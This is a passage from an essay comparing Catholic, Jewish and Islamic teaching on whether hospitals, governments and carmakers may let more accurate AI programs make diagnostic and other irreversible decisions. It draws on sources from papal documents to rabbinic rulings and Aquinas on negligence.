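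No. 198 is much stricter. Leo argues that moral judgment is more than calculation because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognizing the other as a person. He concludes that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems, and that the greater consistency of machines would not make this permissible. The paragraph is in a passage on war, and it has no direct bearing on hospitals if "otherwise irreversible" applies only to war. If the phrase applies everywhere, the paragraph also forbids letting a program decide whether to amputate.

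The surrounding text favors the narrow reading. In no. 200, Leo asks for a clear chain of human responsibility, human control over lethal force, and an international framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure. The American bishops' *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (USCCB, 2026) presents no. 198 as teaching on autonomous weapons, which can find and kill people or destroy targets without a human operator. In that context, an irreversible but non-lethal decision might be one to destroy a city's waterworks. Francis's earlier demand that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, which the Vatican quotes in no. 100 of *Antiqua et Nova*, was also about weapons.

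Leo's reason supports the wide reading. If moral judgment requires a conscience and the recognition of another person, a surgeon deciding whether to amputate needs both as much as a soldier choosing a target does. The USCCB itself uses broader language at one point, writing that judgments over life and death must remain bound to living consciences.

The narrow reading is the better account of what Leo forbids. He is unlikely to have meant to settle the use of AI in hospitals with two words in a discussion of weapons. The wide reading also forbids too much. A driverless car that swerves makes an irreversible and possibly lethal choice, so the wide reading would seem to ban the car even if it killed far fewer people than human drivers do. The cases also differ morally, because a weapon that selects a target is choosing someone to kill, while a program that recommends a drug is part of an attempt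 to heal, even if the drug proves fatal.

But a Catholic who accepts Leo's reason still has to explain why it should apply only in war. The answer matters little for medicine, because no. 74 already covers treatment decisions, including reversible ones such as a change of blood-pressure pills. It matters more for cars and courts, which no. 74 does not mention.

Critics may feel that Leo's remark about consistency misses their point, because they care about how many patients die, and a program that overlooks the same kind of bleed every time is consistent. But his reason applies equally to accuracy. If moral judgment is not calculation, then a machine that calculates more accurately is no closer to making a moral judgment. Critics can still dispute whether every decision with grave consequences is a moral judgment in this sense, since whether a scan shows a bleed looks like a question of fact.

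### Who can bear an obligation

Mohammed Ghaly, a professor of Islam and biomedical ethics at Hamad bin Khalifa University in Qatar, reaches a similar premise from Islamic sources. He is the lead author of *AI and Healthcare Ethics* (2024), a report for the World Innovation Summit for Health (WISH). His argument relies on *taklif*, the religious obligation that makes a being answerable to God for what it does. According to mainstream Muslim scholars, only humans, angels and jinn (supernatural spirits) bear this obligation. Animals, plants and inanimate objects do not, even if some of their behavior resembles human reasoning. Humans are therefore the only beings in the visible world who bear it, according to the WISH summary.

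Ghaly argues that a program could not join the list by becoming more capable. He draws on al-Zarkashi, a scholar who died in 1392 and held that the mental capacity behind accountability is a gift from God, not an acquired skill. On this view, better training and more data cannot make a machine accountable, whatever level of reasoning it reaches. A doctor therefore cannot pass accountability for a patient or an error to a machine, and remains answerable to God and to the legal and professional authorities.

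Ghaly and the Vatican agree that only humans can answer for a decision. The Vatican infers that a human must make it, but Ghaly does not, and asks instead how humans should divide the liability. He expects the traditional model, in which the individual physician bears it, to give way to the joint liability of medical teams or the corporate liability of institutions. A regulator may be liable if a device it licensed injures someone, designers may be liable for a design error, and data scientists for unjustified bias in the data.

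Other parts of Ghaly's framework come closer to requiring a human decision. In *Islamic ethico-legal perspectives on medical accountability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), a medical intervention always requires God's permission, the patient's consent and a competent physician to perform it. The last requirement seems to exclude a hospital without doctors. It does not clearly exclude a doctor who carries out a program's recommendation, since Ghaly counts the proficient use of medical tools as part of competence. He also does not think doctors must understand how the program works. If no human can understand a system's inner workings, a doctor is not guilty of ignorance for failing to understand them, but she must still assess how well the system performs and tell patients about its benefits, risks and limits.

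*Artificial Intelligence and Islamic Medical Ethics* adds a concern about intention (*niyyah*), which Islamic ethics emphasizes along with accountability. Ghaly also includes good intentions among the conditions of medical practice. Although a program has no intentions of its own, the people who install it may intend to heal the sick or merely to save on salaries. A religious hospital therefore has a reason to examine its motives for delegating a decision, which may be good.

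### If the machine is the better diagnostician

Religious writers also give reasons that depend on the mistakes machines make now. Daly tells Christian that health data come mainly from white and wealthier patients and that Black women and immigrants are seriously underrepresented, so programs will give these patients worse results. The Vatican warns in no. 75 that an error built into a system can multiply and produce social inequality. These are good reasons to test a program on the patients it will serve, and not to use it on them if it does badly. But if the program became more accurate for those patients than their doctors, the same concern would favor using it.

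Other worries are only partly about error. Pegoraro and Ars ask that doctors be able to explain a program's recommendations, both to catch hidden mistakes and to give patients an explanation. A long record of good results would make catching mistakes less urgent, but it would not give patients an explanation. The worry that doctors will lose skill is similar. In *Human Dignity vs. Modern Medicine* (2025), Barbara Golder, a Catholic physician and lawyer, cites an MIT study in which heavy users of ChatGPT did worse at assigned tasks without it. This loss of skill endangers patients as long as they need doctors who can work unaided or catch the program's errors. If the program were nearly perfect, the loss would mostly affect the doctors.

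Three reasons for keeping the decision human would hold even if machines made no errors: a machine has no conscience, cannot answer for what it does, and cannot care for a patient as another person can. Critics can still question how strongly each reason supports human judgment. Conscience matters when someone has to weigh a patient's fears against a medical risk, but much less when someone has to find a clot on an image. Institutions can answer for decisions that no individual made, as Ghaly's proposals suggest.

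Catholic writers on medicine develop the argument from relationship most fully. Daly (2026), in *Putting Ethics Into Practice*, draws on the physician and ethicist Edmund Pellegrino, who distinguished a healer from a "body mechanic" and held that healing arises from the personal relationship between healer and patient. Daly's example is Jesus' cure of a man with leprosy. Jesus touched him, which people in the ancient world rarely did to anyone with the disease, and so began to restore him to his community as well as to health. A program that cured the leprosy would have restored only his health.

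The story shows why a sick person needs another human being, but not why that human being must also choose the drug. The theologian Paul Scherz told the Boston conference that AI could improve diagnosis and give practitioners more time with patients, though he also feared that a focus on metrics would prevent deeper encounters. If AI does free up that time, a doctor who leaves the diagnosis to a program might be a better companion to the patient. A defender can answer that patients trust doctors partly because doctors decide and then stand by the decision, and that a doctor who only passes on a program's conclusions does neither. That is plausible for a choice about surgery late in life, but less so for treating a urinary tract infection.

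Some Catholic writers concede that machines may already diagnose better than people. Golder writes that computer-assisted diagnosis is "far superior" to human diagnosis, if the studies are to be believed. She asks why the machine should not then do the job, and answers that medicine run by AI lacks a human element. She describes taking her brother, who had cancer, to a cardiologist. When she asked to join him, the receptionist texted the staff instead of getting up to open the door, and nobody came because they never received the message. Golder also thinks that some patients may reveal a frightening lump, or a symptom that turns a routine call into an emergency, only through contact with a person.

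These examples depend on accuracy more than they seem to. A better system could avoid losing a message, and researchers can test whether patients disclose more to people than to programs. Golder takes her more general standard from an Amish bishop, who judged a new technology by what it would do to his community and its way of life. She accordingly approves of telemedicine, because it connects doctors with patients who are far away. By that standard, she might also accept a program that read scans in a back room, where patients never meet the radiologist anyway.

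In the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethics and Artificial Intelligence*, Joseph Meaney makes a similar concession. He describes a telemedicine experiment in which an AI system diagnosed patients correctly more often than clinicians did, and he finds this unsurprising, since people get tired and forget rare diseases. He still wants people with moral consciences to make the judgments. He argues that acting ethically requires understanding why one is acting, and that nobody can gain this understanding by surrendering the reasoning to a computer. But doctors have long prescribed drugs without fully understanding how they work, on the evidence that patients who took them recovered. Similarly, a doctor who follows a program because it has proved more reliable than her own judgment understands why she is following it.

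Meaney's most striking example is from the Cold War, when, he writes, human beings refused to launch nuclear missiles that automated systems would have launched. This is a powerful case for human judgment, but it depends on the number of lives saved. If the officers had fired and the machines had held back, the same reasoning would favor the machines. Golder's position does not depend on humans making the right decision. She wants Catholic institutions to refuse technology that distorts human relationships, and she expects this to require sacrifice. A hospital can choose to give up its own money, but if its refusal means that a tumor is not found in time, the harm falls on a patient who may not know that the hospital had a choice.

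## Religious duties to heal and to rescue

A Catholic hospital that follows Golder and refuses a better program gives up a benefit that belongs partly to its patients. Some believers think a religious hospital has no right to do this, because God commands people to heal the sick and rescue those in danger. Jews, Christians and Muslims all recognize such duties. But the people who defined them were thinking of swimmers, surgeons and herbs, so anyone who claims the duties favor a program that makes fewer mistakes than a doctor needs a further argument.

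### The drowning man and the hired rescuer

Leviticus 19:16 forbids standing idly by another person's blood. At Sanhedrin 73a in the Talmud, the central record of rabbinic law and debate, the rabbis conclude from this verse that anyone who sees a person drowning, or under attack by bandits or a wild animal, must try to save them. The rabbis also read Deuteronomy 22:2, which requires people to return lost property, as covering a neighbor's life and health, so they ask why Leviticus 19:16 is also needed. In the translation on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, they answer that nobody has to hire workers to recover a neighbor's lost property, but Leviticus 19:16 obliges a rescuer to go to the trouble and expense of hiring help.

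A bystander who cannot swim must therefore look for someone who can, because jumping in and doing his best doesn't fulfill the duty. In a summary that appears in *The Bystander's Duty to Rescue in Jewish Law* (2020), the 12th-century jurist Maimonides also applies the verse to a person who hears of a plot against someone else and keeps quiet. Jachter (2020) explains in *Self Driving Cars* that the medieval commentator Rashi took the verse to mean that a rescuer must try every avenue.

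On this reading, saving the drowning man matters much more than who saves him. A hospital that lets a program read scans because it finds more bleeds than the radiologists do is like a bystander who hires a stronger swimmer. The swimmer in the Talmud is human, but the rabbis probably wouldn't have objected to using a tool, such as a rope.

The comparison is also weak because the man in the river will drown if nobody acts, whereas the patient already has a radiologist. A bystander who sends a good swimmer has not stood idly by, even if a slightly better one was sitting on the bank. Leviticus 19:16 plainly condemns leaving a scan unread when a program could read it, as can happen where radiologists are scarce. It is much less clear that the verse condemns having a good radiologist read the scan when a program would read it better.

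Maimonides' case of the plot is closer to the brain scan. Once a program has flagged a bleed, the hospital has information that may save the patient's life. Jason Weiner, the senior rabbi at the Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles, writes in *AI in Medicine* (Jewish Action, spring 2026) that doctors have a duty to act on such information. He suggests that if AI improves patients' outcomes, Jewish law may require doctors to use it responsibly. But he thinks it generally wise to keep humans in the loop, so the duty he has in mind is to consult the program rather than let it decide alone.

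### What to do when the danger is uncertain

No program is certain to save a particular patient, but in Jewish law a chance of saving someone is often enough to create a duty. Pikuach nefesh, the principle that saving life overrides almost every other commandment, applies even when it is uncertain whether anyone is in danger. If a wall collapses on the Sabbath and someone may be under it, people must dig, although digging is normally forbidden that day.

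The rabbis applied this even to Yom Kippur, a day of fasting. In the Shulchan Aruch, an authoritative 16th-century code of Jewish law, Joseph Karo considered what a sick person should do when doctors disagree about whether fasting is safe.

| Doctors who say the patient must eat | Doctors who say the patient may fast | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | Eat |
| Two | Two | Eat |
| Two | A hundred | Eat |
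| One | Two | Fast, unless the one is a preeminent expert |

The rabbis accepted many false alarms, in which a doctor wrongly tells a patient to eat on Yom Kippur, to avoid a few missed cases, in which a doctor wrongly lets a patient fast. They did so because an unnecessary meal is a far smaller loss than a death. Following the hundred doctors would have made them right more often, but they would have missed more patients who needed to eat.

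Suppose a program counts as one of the doctors. If it flags a danger and the radiologist sees none, the rule for a tie is to treat the danger as real, so the radiologist could not simply override the flag. The same applies if only the radiologist sees danger. Because the rule favors the warning regardless of who errs less often, it supports using both. Greater skill also counts mostly when it supports a warning. A preeminent expert who says a patient should eat prevails over two ordinary doctors, but according to Moses Isserles, whose glosses accompany Karo's code, a greater expert who says the patient should fast does not prevail over one lesser doctor who disagrees. Some later authorities would follow the greater expert in that case too.

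The Yom Kippur rule also depends on there being a cautious choice. A patient who may be in danger can eat with little risk of harm. A stroke patient has no such option, because giving the clot-dissolving drug and withholding it are both dangerous. When either mistake can be deadly, the doctor has to know how likely each one is, so accuracy matters in a way the rule does not address.

Whether a program should count as a doctor is uncertain. Karo accepted a non-Jewish expert's opinion, which suggests that he cared more about medical skill than religious standing. But a non-Jewish doctor is a person who can be held responsible for the advice.

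Karo praises those who hurry to break the Sabbath in an emergency and says that anyone who stops to ask sheds blood. He means asking a rabbi whether the treatment is permitted, so he is not condemning a doctor who checks a diagnosis. Still, his remark shows that delay can be a wrong. A ten-minute review is harmless for a stable patient with back pain, but may not be for someone with a clot in the lung.

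### When a greater doctor is present

Karo's rules for physicians, at Yoreh De'ah 336:1, are his closest parallel to the choice between a doctor and a better program. In Sefaria's translation, he writes that the Torah permits physicians to heal, and that healing is a religious duty that falls under saving life. He says a doctor who withholds treatment sheds blood, even if another doctor is available, because a patient may not merit a cure from just anyone. But he adds that nobody should practice medicine without being an expert, or when someone greater is there, and that a doctor who does so also sheds blood.

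Taken literally, Karo's "greater" does not apply to a program that outperforms the doctor, because he is comparing two practitioners who each have a duty to heal and can be guilty of bloodshed. A program has no duties and cannot be guilty of anything.

The reason for the rule supports the opposite conclusion. According to a note to the translation, the rule follows from the principle that only experts may decide questions of Torah law. If someone needs an expert to rule on a pot or a chicken, a sick person needs one all the more. The rule protects patients from second-rate treatment, which is just as dangerous whether the better alternative was a person or a machine. A skeptic could reply that storing every rabbinic text would not make a program a rabbi, so "expert" in the principle may mean a person.

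Another interpretation avoids this difficulty by treating the program as an instrument. A doctor who uses it well is a greater expert than one who doesn't, so a doctor who refuses to use it should step aside for a colleague who will. This is a strong religious argument against banning AI from hospitals, but it leaves a human in charge. To justify delegating decisions to the program, critics need Emanuel's claim that the program alone does better than the doctor and program together. If that were true of a task, the supervising doctor would be the lesser expert and ought to step aside.

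Eliezer Waldenberg, a 20th-century authority on Jewish medical law, limited the rule in two ways. It applies only when the greater expert is readily available, and it does not apply to conditions that a lesser expert is competent to treat and whose treatment is well known. A program in the hospital's own computers easily meets the first requirement. The second limit is awkward for critics because it exempts common, well-understood conditions such as high blood pressure and urinary tract infections, which Wachter would let AI treat. Waldenberg would let an ordinary competent doctor go on treating these. He would insist on the greater expert for difficult illnesses, where many people most want a human doctor.

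Patients have even more freedom than doctors. Maimonides let people break the Sabbath on the instructions of a local physician, and a note in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Sabbath* explains that they need not seek a greater expert farther away. The Israeli rabbi Yitzchak Zilberstein finds support for this in the story of Moses' mother, who hid her baby in a wicker basket instead of a stronger one. One commentator explains that the wicker was not dangerous and that she had no duty to pay for extra protection. Similarly, a patient with a competent doctor need not look for the best one.

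This reply works only if the ordinary doctor is safe enough. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, another leading Israeli authority, regarded a risk as a possible danger to life if most people would fear and avoid it. In the hypothetical hospital described earlier, a doctor working alone missed 15 percent of patients with a deadly illness, and the program missed 8 percent. Most people who knew those figures would probably fear the doctor's error rate and want the program, so the wicker basket would be the wrong comparison.

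A patient's own choice also matters. Asher Weiss, a contemporary Israeli authority, holds that patients may decline better care, but once they choose it, others have a duty to help them get it. He uses this principle to explain why people may break the Sabbath to reach a better specialist, even though seeing one is optional. If the principle extends to programs, a patient who asks to rely on the program's diagnosis has a claim that the hospital should take seriously. A hospital would ignore that claim if it always required a doctor's approval, and it would ignore patients who ask for a human being if it fully automated diagnosis.

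### Accuracy and affection

Some rabbis put skill above other virtues in a doctor. Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority of the 20th century, advised patients to choose a more expert doctor who did not observe Jewish law over a less expert one who was God-fearing. The same reasoning might allow patients to rely on a machine with superior skill, even though it has no faith.

Others value a doctor who shares the patient's suffering, a quality that is hard to rank. When the rabbinic judge Yechezkel Abramsky fell ill, his attendant urged him to see a famous professor instead of the local doctor. Abramsky replied that airline passengers don't ask for the pilot's credentials, because the pilot is on the plane with them, and that his own doctor was enduring the illness with him. No program does this. But the story is only limited support for choosing a doctor this way, because passengers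 also rely on a licensing system to keep bad pilots out of the cockpit, and a pilot's sympathy doesn't help them if he can't land the plane.

A caring doctor may also save lives. Weiner (2024), in *Using Precedents of Jewish Law to Approach CRISPR and AI*, cites research that links loneliness to early death, and a strong bond between doctor and patient to better results. If treatment by programs made patients lonelier, that would offset some of the benefit of more accurate diagnosis. Like Scherz, Weiner hopes AI will give doctors more time with patients, though he notes that hospitals might use the time to schedule more appointments.

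Weiner's article in Jewish Action describes a conflict between accuracy and affection in decisions for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Doctors usually ask the family what the patient would want. In an unpublished study at the University of Florida, relatives predicted patients' preferences correctly about 40 percent of the time, and an AI system about 75 percent. Auerbach thought that doctors consult the family because it knows the patient's wishes best. Weiner argues that, on this view, a more reliable program could overrule the family. Feinstein's reasoning implies that patients would want what their family suggests, because the family loves them. If so, the program's more accurate predictions do not make it a better decision-maker.

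Weiner leaves the final decision with those closest to the patient. That is reasonable for a choice about how someone's life should end, where a relative's love may be part of what makes the choice right. But Weiner's approach gives little guidance on reading a scan, because love does not help a relative detect a bleed in the brain.

### The Samaritan's innkeeper

In the parable of the Good Samaritan, two religious men pass by a wounded traveler before the Samaritan treats him with oil and wine and takes him to an inn. The next day, he pays the innkeeper to look after the man and promises to cover any further expense. The Vatican stresses the human encounter, but the Samaritan also leaves the rest of the care to the innkeeper while remaining responsible for it. This makes the parable a strong model for Christians who favor delegation, although the Samaritan delegates to a person rather than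 a machine.

Like Leviticus 19:16, the parable condemns people who do nothing and does not compare two ways of helping. James 4:17 defines sins of omission more generally, as failing to do what one knows is right. This could apply to a hospital director who keeps a required review out of habit despite good evidence that it kills more patients than it saves. It would not apply in the same way to a director who keeps the review because she believes a human ought to decide, since even if she is mistaken, she is not ignoring what she knows to be right.

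Catholic teaching limits the duty to preserve one's own life. People must use ordinary means but may refuse extraordinary ones. Pope Pius XII told a group of doctors in 1957 that ordinary means are those that impose no grave burden on oneself or others. The American bishops' directives for Catholic hospitals also ask whether a treatment offers the patient a reasonable hope of benefit without excessive expense. By these tests, a common treatment may be extraordinary for a dying patient, and a new invention may be ordinary. A program that checks a scan the hospital is taking anyway causes no pain and costs little, so it is an ordinary means if it offers a reasonable hope of benefit.

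A Catholic therefore has a duty to accept such a program when the alternative is no diagnosis. The duty is weaker when a competent radiologist is available, because ordinary means need not be the best means. Francisco de Vitoria, a 16th-century Spanish theologian, held that people do not have to eat the healthiest food or move to the healthiest place to live longer. By the same reasoning, a patient may be free to choose a good radiologist over a better program.

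Older Catholic moralists also counted intense dread or shame as a burden that could excuse someone from treatment. A patient horrified at the thought of treatment by a machine could appeal to this. But the distinction concerns what patients must accept, not what hospitals may withhold. Vitoria's patient can give up the healthier food for himself, but a hospital that declines the more accurate program decides for other people, most of whom feel no horror and were never asked.

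### How certain a cure must be

Malik (2014), in *Islamic bioethics of ordinary and extraordinary means of medical treatment*, applies the same distinction to Islamic law and concludes that treatment is obligatory if going without it leads to death or the loss of an organ. Many classical Muslim jurists were more hesitant, and the usual view in several schools was that a sick person may refuse medicine and die without sin. This view may seem surprising, since Quran 5:32 compares saving one life to saving all of humanity, and the preservation of life, *hifz al-nafs*, is one of the recognized aims of Islamic law.

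The Prophet Muhammad told his followers to seek treatment, because God has created a cure for every illness except old age. But he also praised people who avoided cauterization, a common treatment of the time, and relied on God alone. Jurists disagreed about how to reconcile the two sayings. Some thought patient endurance showed greater trust in God, while others answered that the Prophet himself had sought treatment and that God creates the cure as well as the disease.

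The other reason was that medicine often failed. Al-Mawsili, a 13th-century jurist of the Hanafi school, held that people who starve themselves to death sin, but those who refuse medicine and die do not. His reasoning was that food certainly relieves hunger, while medicine might not work and the patient might recover without it. The four main schools of Sunni law differed in their usual rulings and in how much certainty they required before treatment became a duty.

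| School | Usual ruling on seeking treatment | When treatment becomes a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | Permitted | For some jurists, when patients know from experience that it works |
| Maliki | Permitted | When physicians are certain that it works and the patient would otherwise die |
| Shafi'i | Recommended | When its benefit is certain or, for some jurists, highly probable |
| Hanbali | Permitted, but enduring the illness is better | Usually never |

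A more accurate system could change the ruling by making a cure more certain. Ignoring recovery without treatment, a patient's chance of a cure is roughly the chance of a correct diagnosis multiplied by the chance that the right treatment works. Suppose the treatment works in 90 percent of patients. The doctor from the invented hospital finds 85 percent of cases, so the chance of a cure is 76.5 percent. The program finds 92 percent, which raises the chance to 82.8 percent. A jurist who demands certainty will still say that the patient may refuse treatment.

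Even a perfect diagnosis could not raise the chance of a cure above 90 percent, because the treatment sometimes fails. Better diagnosis can make a cure nearly certain only when the treatment hardly ever fails. If the treatment worked in 99 percent of patients, a program that was right 99.5 percent of the time would raise the chance of a cure to 98.5 percent, which many jurists might regard as close enough to certainty to create a duty. Better prediction could also remove a duty by identifying patients who would recover without treatment. Al-Mawsili excused patients partly because they might recover on their own.

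The theologian al-Ghazali (d. 1111) held that people can know by repeated experience that a substance is a laxative, just as they know that water quenches thirst. An expert who has seen many cases can be certain of things that a layperson cannot. On this view, a long record of correct diagnoses could justify confidence that a program is reliable, even if nobody understood how it worked. Maliki and many Shafi'i jurists would accept such a judgment from physicians. The case is harder to make for Hanafis who require the patient to be certain, because someone who gets appendicitis once has no personal experience of having it cured.

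Modern jurists rely less on the certainty of a cure. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists from many Muslim countries, permits treatment partly because it preserves life. Its *Resolution No. 67 (5/7) Medical Treatments* (1992) makes treatment obligatory if going without it may lead to death, disability or the loss of an organ, or if the disease may spread. For a patient with a possible bleed in the brain, the resolution would seem to require some treatment whether a doctor or a program had found the bleed.

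The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) permits the development and use of AI on several conditions, including that it bring benefit and prevent harm. It sets no rule about who must make medical decisions. A Muslim hospital could reasonably conclude that it may use a more accurate program, but the resolution doesn't require it to. To conclude that it must, the hospital would have to combine this resolution with the one from 1992 and show that patients face death or disability without the program.

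### Why an unsolved dilemma need not stop a car

The duties to heal concern sick people who need a doctor, while driverless cars would mostly help people who are not yet in danger. In *Driverless cars belong in Israel*, Nathan Posner nevertheless applies Leviticus 19:16 to these cars, along with the command in Deuteronomy 4:15 to guard one's life. He estimates that driver error kills about 1.17 million people a year and expects driverless cars to prevent most of those deaths.

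Others worry about what the cars will do in a crash that they cannot avoid. In one of several such questions put to Zilberstein, a car that cannot stop will kill many people if it goes straight and one person if it swerves. The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham argues in his lecture *Dilemmas in Matters of Human Life* that people can approve the cars without solving these cases. He assumes that driverless cars react better than people and will save many lives overall. Programmers don't know what a car should do in Zilberstein's case, but they wouldn't know what to do as drivers either. The law still lets them drive, so their ignorance shouldn't disqualify the cars they program.

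Someone at the lecture objects that drivers may make good decisions that they cannot explain. Abraham answers that researchers can study unconscious decisions too, and presumably programmers could then copy the good ones. He gives more weight to the fact that human drivers make different mistakes, which may partly cancel out, while thousands of cars with the same program will all make the same choice. He mentions that programmers could add some randomness. That would vary the mistakes without improving any single decision, and many people would be appalled to learn that a car had decided partly at random.

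Jachter explains that Jewish law forbids killing one innocent person to save several others. A driver who swerves into someone in a panic may be excused, but a programmer has time to think and decides in advance that the car will swerve into one person. Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz, a 20th-century authority known as the Chazon Ish, thought it might be permissible to deflect an arrow from many people toward one, because the act is essentially a rescue. Even if he was wrong, the prohibition would rule out only the instruction to swerve. The car could brake and stay in its lane, and it could still prevent the ordinary crashes that people cause by being drunk, tired or distracted.

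Abraham convincingly rebuts the demand that the cars be morally perfect, which nobody asks of human drivers. But he assumes that the cars are safer without showing it, and he does not answer Leo's claim that a machine without a conscience should not make irreversible decisions. Someone who accepts that claim will object to the car even when it makes a choice that everyone knows is right.

### The patient "before us"

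The classical duties to rescue usually concern a particular person, while the lives a safer car would save are statistical. The bystander in Sanhedrin 73a sees the man in the river, and in Sefaria's *Sefer HaChinukh*, a medieval guide to the commandments, the duty arises when someone sees a person in danger of death and can help.

The 18th-century rabbi Yechezkel Landau of Prague, known as the Noda B'Yehuda after his book, held that pikuach nefesh applies only when a patient is present. A man in London had died after gallstone surgery, and his doctors wanted to dissect the body so that they could operate more safely on others. Jewish law forbids disfiguring the dead, but this prohibition gives way to saving life. In a lecture for Yeshivat Har Etzion, a religious college in Israel, Chaim Navon quotes Landau's reply. If a patient who needed the knowledge were "before us", even a doubtful chance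 of saving him would justify breaking the law, but there was no such patient, only the possibility of a future one.

Landau argued that if a possible future patient were enough to justify an exception, people could grind medicines and sharpen surgical knives every Sabbath, since someone might fall ill that night, and the exceptions would never end. In the text on Sefaria, he also feared that doctors would go on to dissect everyone who died. Moses Sofer, a younger authority known as the Chatam Sofer, agreed. In Sefaria's *End-of-Life in Halakha #7*, he writes that an autopsy would almost certainly be permissible if another patient had a similar disease, but that a man who sells his body to train future doctors is not saving a life in the relevant sense.

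Landau's rule limits when people may break a commandment to save a life. It does not restrict preparations that break no commandment, such as grinding medicines on a weekday. A hospital that installs a more accurate program, or a city that admits safer taxis, usually breaks no Jewish law, so the absence of a patient "before us" is no reason to refuse the technology. If a religious prohibition does apply, however, supporters cannot use pikuach nefesh to override it without such a patient.

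In diagnosis, moreover, the patient is often before us. Nobody knows which of the hospital's stroke patients the program will save, but they are all already there, and Jewish law does not require certainty that treatment will help. Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, is harder. If a program advises a hospital to keep its last intensive-care bed free because a sicker patient will probably arrive within an hour, Landau's rule suggests giving the bed to the patient who is already there. Weiner, in Jewish Action, says that rabbis may consider predictions of survival but may not accept judgments that some people's lives are worth more than others'.

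### How later rabbis widened the rule

Later authorities found Landau's line hard to defend, since sick people exist even if they are in another town. The Chazon Ish argued that what matters is how common the danger is, not whether a patient is present. During an epidemic, everyone can count as being in danger, like the people of a border town under siege. He still rejected remote possibilities. He reasoned that nobody may make weapons on the Sabbath in peacetime, and that people are bad at predicting the future, so something they expect to save lives may turn out to be an obstacle.

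Both halves of the Chazon Ish's reasoning apply to driverless cars. Road deaths happen every day, so by the first half, the next victim is close enough to count. The second half is a reason for caution about forecasts. When Posner predicted that driverless cars would prevent most deaths, the cars did not yet exist in their present form, and his prediction carries much less weight than a good record of actual journeys.

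Ben-Zion Uziel, a chief rabbi in Mandatory Palestine and then Israel, added that Landau's comparison with grinding medicine was poor. People can prepare medicine on another day, but if doctors never examine a body with a mysterious disease, they may never learn to cure it. Uziel argued that other people always have the disease, even if nobody has met them yet. Navon similarly argues that some medical student will certainly meet a patient with the same illness later, even though it is uncertain how much one dissection will teach a student.

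The chance that a diagnostic program will save a life depends on how many patients it is used for. Suppose that for every thousand patients, a program would save one who would otherwise die from a missed diagnosis. A doctor who uses it for one patient has a 0.1 percent chance of saving a life, and a doctor who uses it for 100 patients has about a 10 percent chance. A hospital that uses it for 10,000 patients can expect to save ten, and its chance of saving at least one is above 99.99 percent. The concern that Landau called unlikely for one doctor is therefore nearly certain to arise in a large institution.

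Rabbi Yuval Cherlow notes in *Weighing Institutional Factors in the Field of Medical Ethics* that a hospital can now send what it learns from an autopsy to another hospital where someone has the same condition. Landau's strict view still requires an actual patient, but that patient may count as "before us" even in another hospital. In Ynetnews' *When dignity clashes with truth*, Cherlow says that centuries ago strict authorities allowed an autopsy when it could directly save someone with the same disease.

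### What a state owes to people it cannot name

Shlomo Goren, later a chief rabbi of Israel, thought that Landau's rule was made for individuals and did not fit a government. He reasoned that a private doctor may reasonably attend to the patients who come to the door, but a state knows it will need good doctors in ten years and will not have them without dissection. He concluded that, for a state, the future patient already counts as "before us", and he therefore permitted autopsies for medical training. Waldenberg allowed them for poorly understood diseases but not for routine instruction.

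Abraham reaches a similar view from a story about the Second World War, in which the British learned from decoded German messages that bombers would attack Coventry but did not warn the city, because a warning would have revealed that they had broken the code. Zilberstein's father-in-law, the Israeli authority Yosef Shalom Elyashiv, held in a comparable case that one should save the person in danger now, since nobody knows whether the feared future will come. Abraham replies that a private person should think this way, but that a government represents everyone, including the people of Coventry, and may accept a present loss on their behalf to save more lives later. He says this idea was neglected because Jews developed their law without a state for nearly two thousand years.

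Islamic jurists also allow governments powers that private people lack. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's 1992 resolution normally requires a patient's consent to treatment, but it lets the authorities impose treatment in cases such as contagious disease and prevention. Preventive measures protect people whom nobody can yet identify. If officials may compel vaccination to protect them, they can hardly deny responsibility for statistical lives when they license a taxi or write rules for a hospital.

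If Goren is right, the duty to save statistical lives falls mainly on the people who set policy. A radiologist who reads one scan carefully has fulfilled her duty to heal. But the health ministry that decides whether every scan in the country needs a radiologist can see how many patients die under each arrangement. Likewise, a transport ministry deciding whether to admit driverless taxis cannot excuse itself by saying that no particular pedestrian is in danger, since it knows roughly how many will die next year.

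Cherlow accepts Goren's approach but does not want states to sacrifice individuals to the public, or the present to the future, whenever that would save more people. He would consider how much immediate danger the patient is in, whether treatment has begun, and how well the institution can absorb the cost of the treatment. A ministry that followed him could end mandatory review of new scans because the program saves more people on its own. It would have more reason to hesitate before taking a doctor away from a patient in the middle of treatment, even if the statistics were the same.

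## Culpable negligence: when not using a better means is a fault

Nobody intends the deaths that a better program would have prevented. The radiologist who overrules a correct flag is trying to help her patient, and so is the hospital that told her to check every flag. But Jews, Christians and Muslims hold people responsible for some deaths they did not intend, and their scholars have worked out when a failure to act deserves blame. Their cases about ships, arrows and goring oxen apply fairly well to medical software, though they don't always favor it.

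### The absent helmsman

In New Advent's *Question 6. The voluntary and the involuntary*, the 13th-century theologian Thomas Aquinas asks whether people can be responsible for what happens when they do nothing. He imagines a ship that sinks because the helmsman has stopped steering. Aquinas argues that the wreck is the helmsman's fault only if he could have steered and ought to have. If he was unable to steer, or if nobody had entrusted the helm to him, he is not at fault, even if the ship sank because he was away.

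Together with Aquinas's other remarks on negligence, the case suggests five conditions under which failing to use a better means is culpable:

1. A person has a duty of care toward someone.
2. A better means of protecting them is within that person's reach.
3. The person knows this, or would know it after reasonable effort.
4. The person does not use the means, and has no sufficient reason not to.
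5. Harm follows that the means would have prevented.

In a hospital, the duty and the means may belong to different people. A radiologist has a duty to her patients, but she cannot use a program the hospital has not bought. The director can buy it, though he may never meet a patient. For Aquinas, the person at the helm would be the director, since running a hospital surely includes a duty to the people in it.

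A person can be negligent without causing harm, although harm makes a negligent person answerable for an injury. In New Advent's *Question 54. Negligence*, Aquinas defines negligence as a lack of due solicitude, the attentive care people should bring to their duties. A doctor who never opens the program's report is negligent even on a day when every scan is clear.

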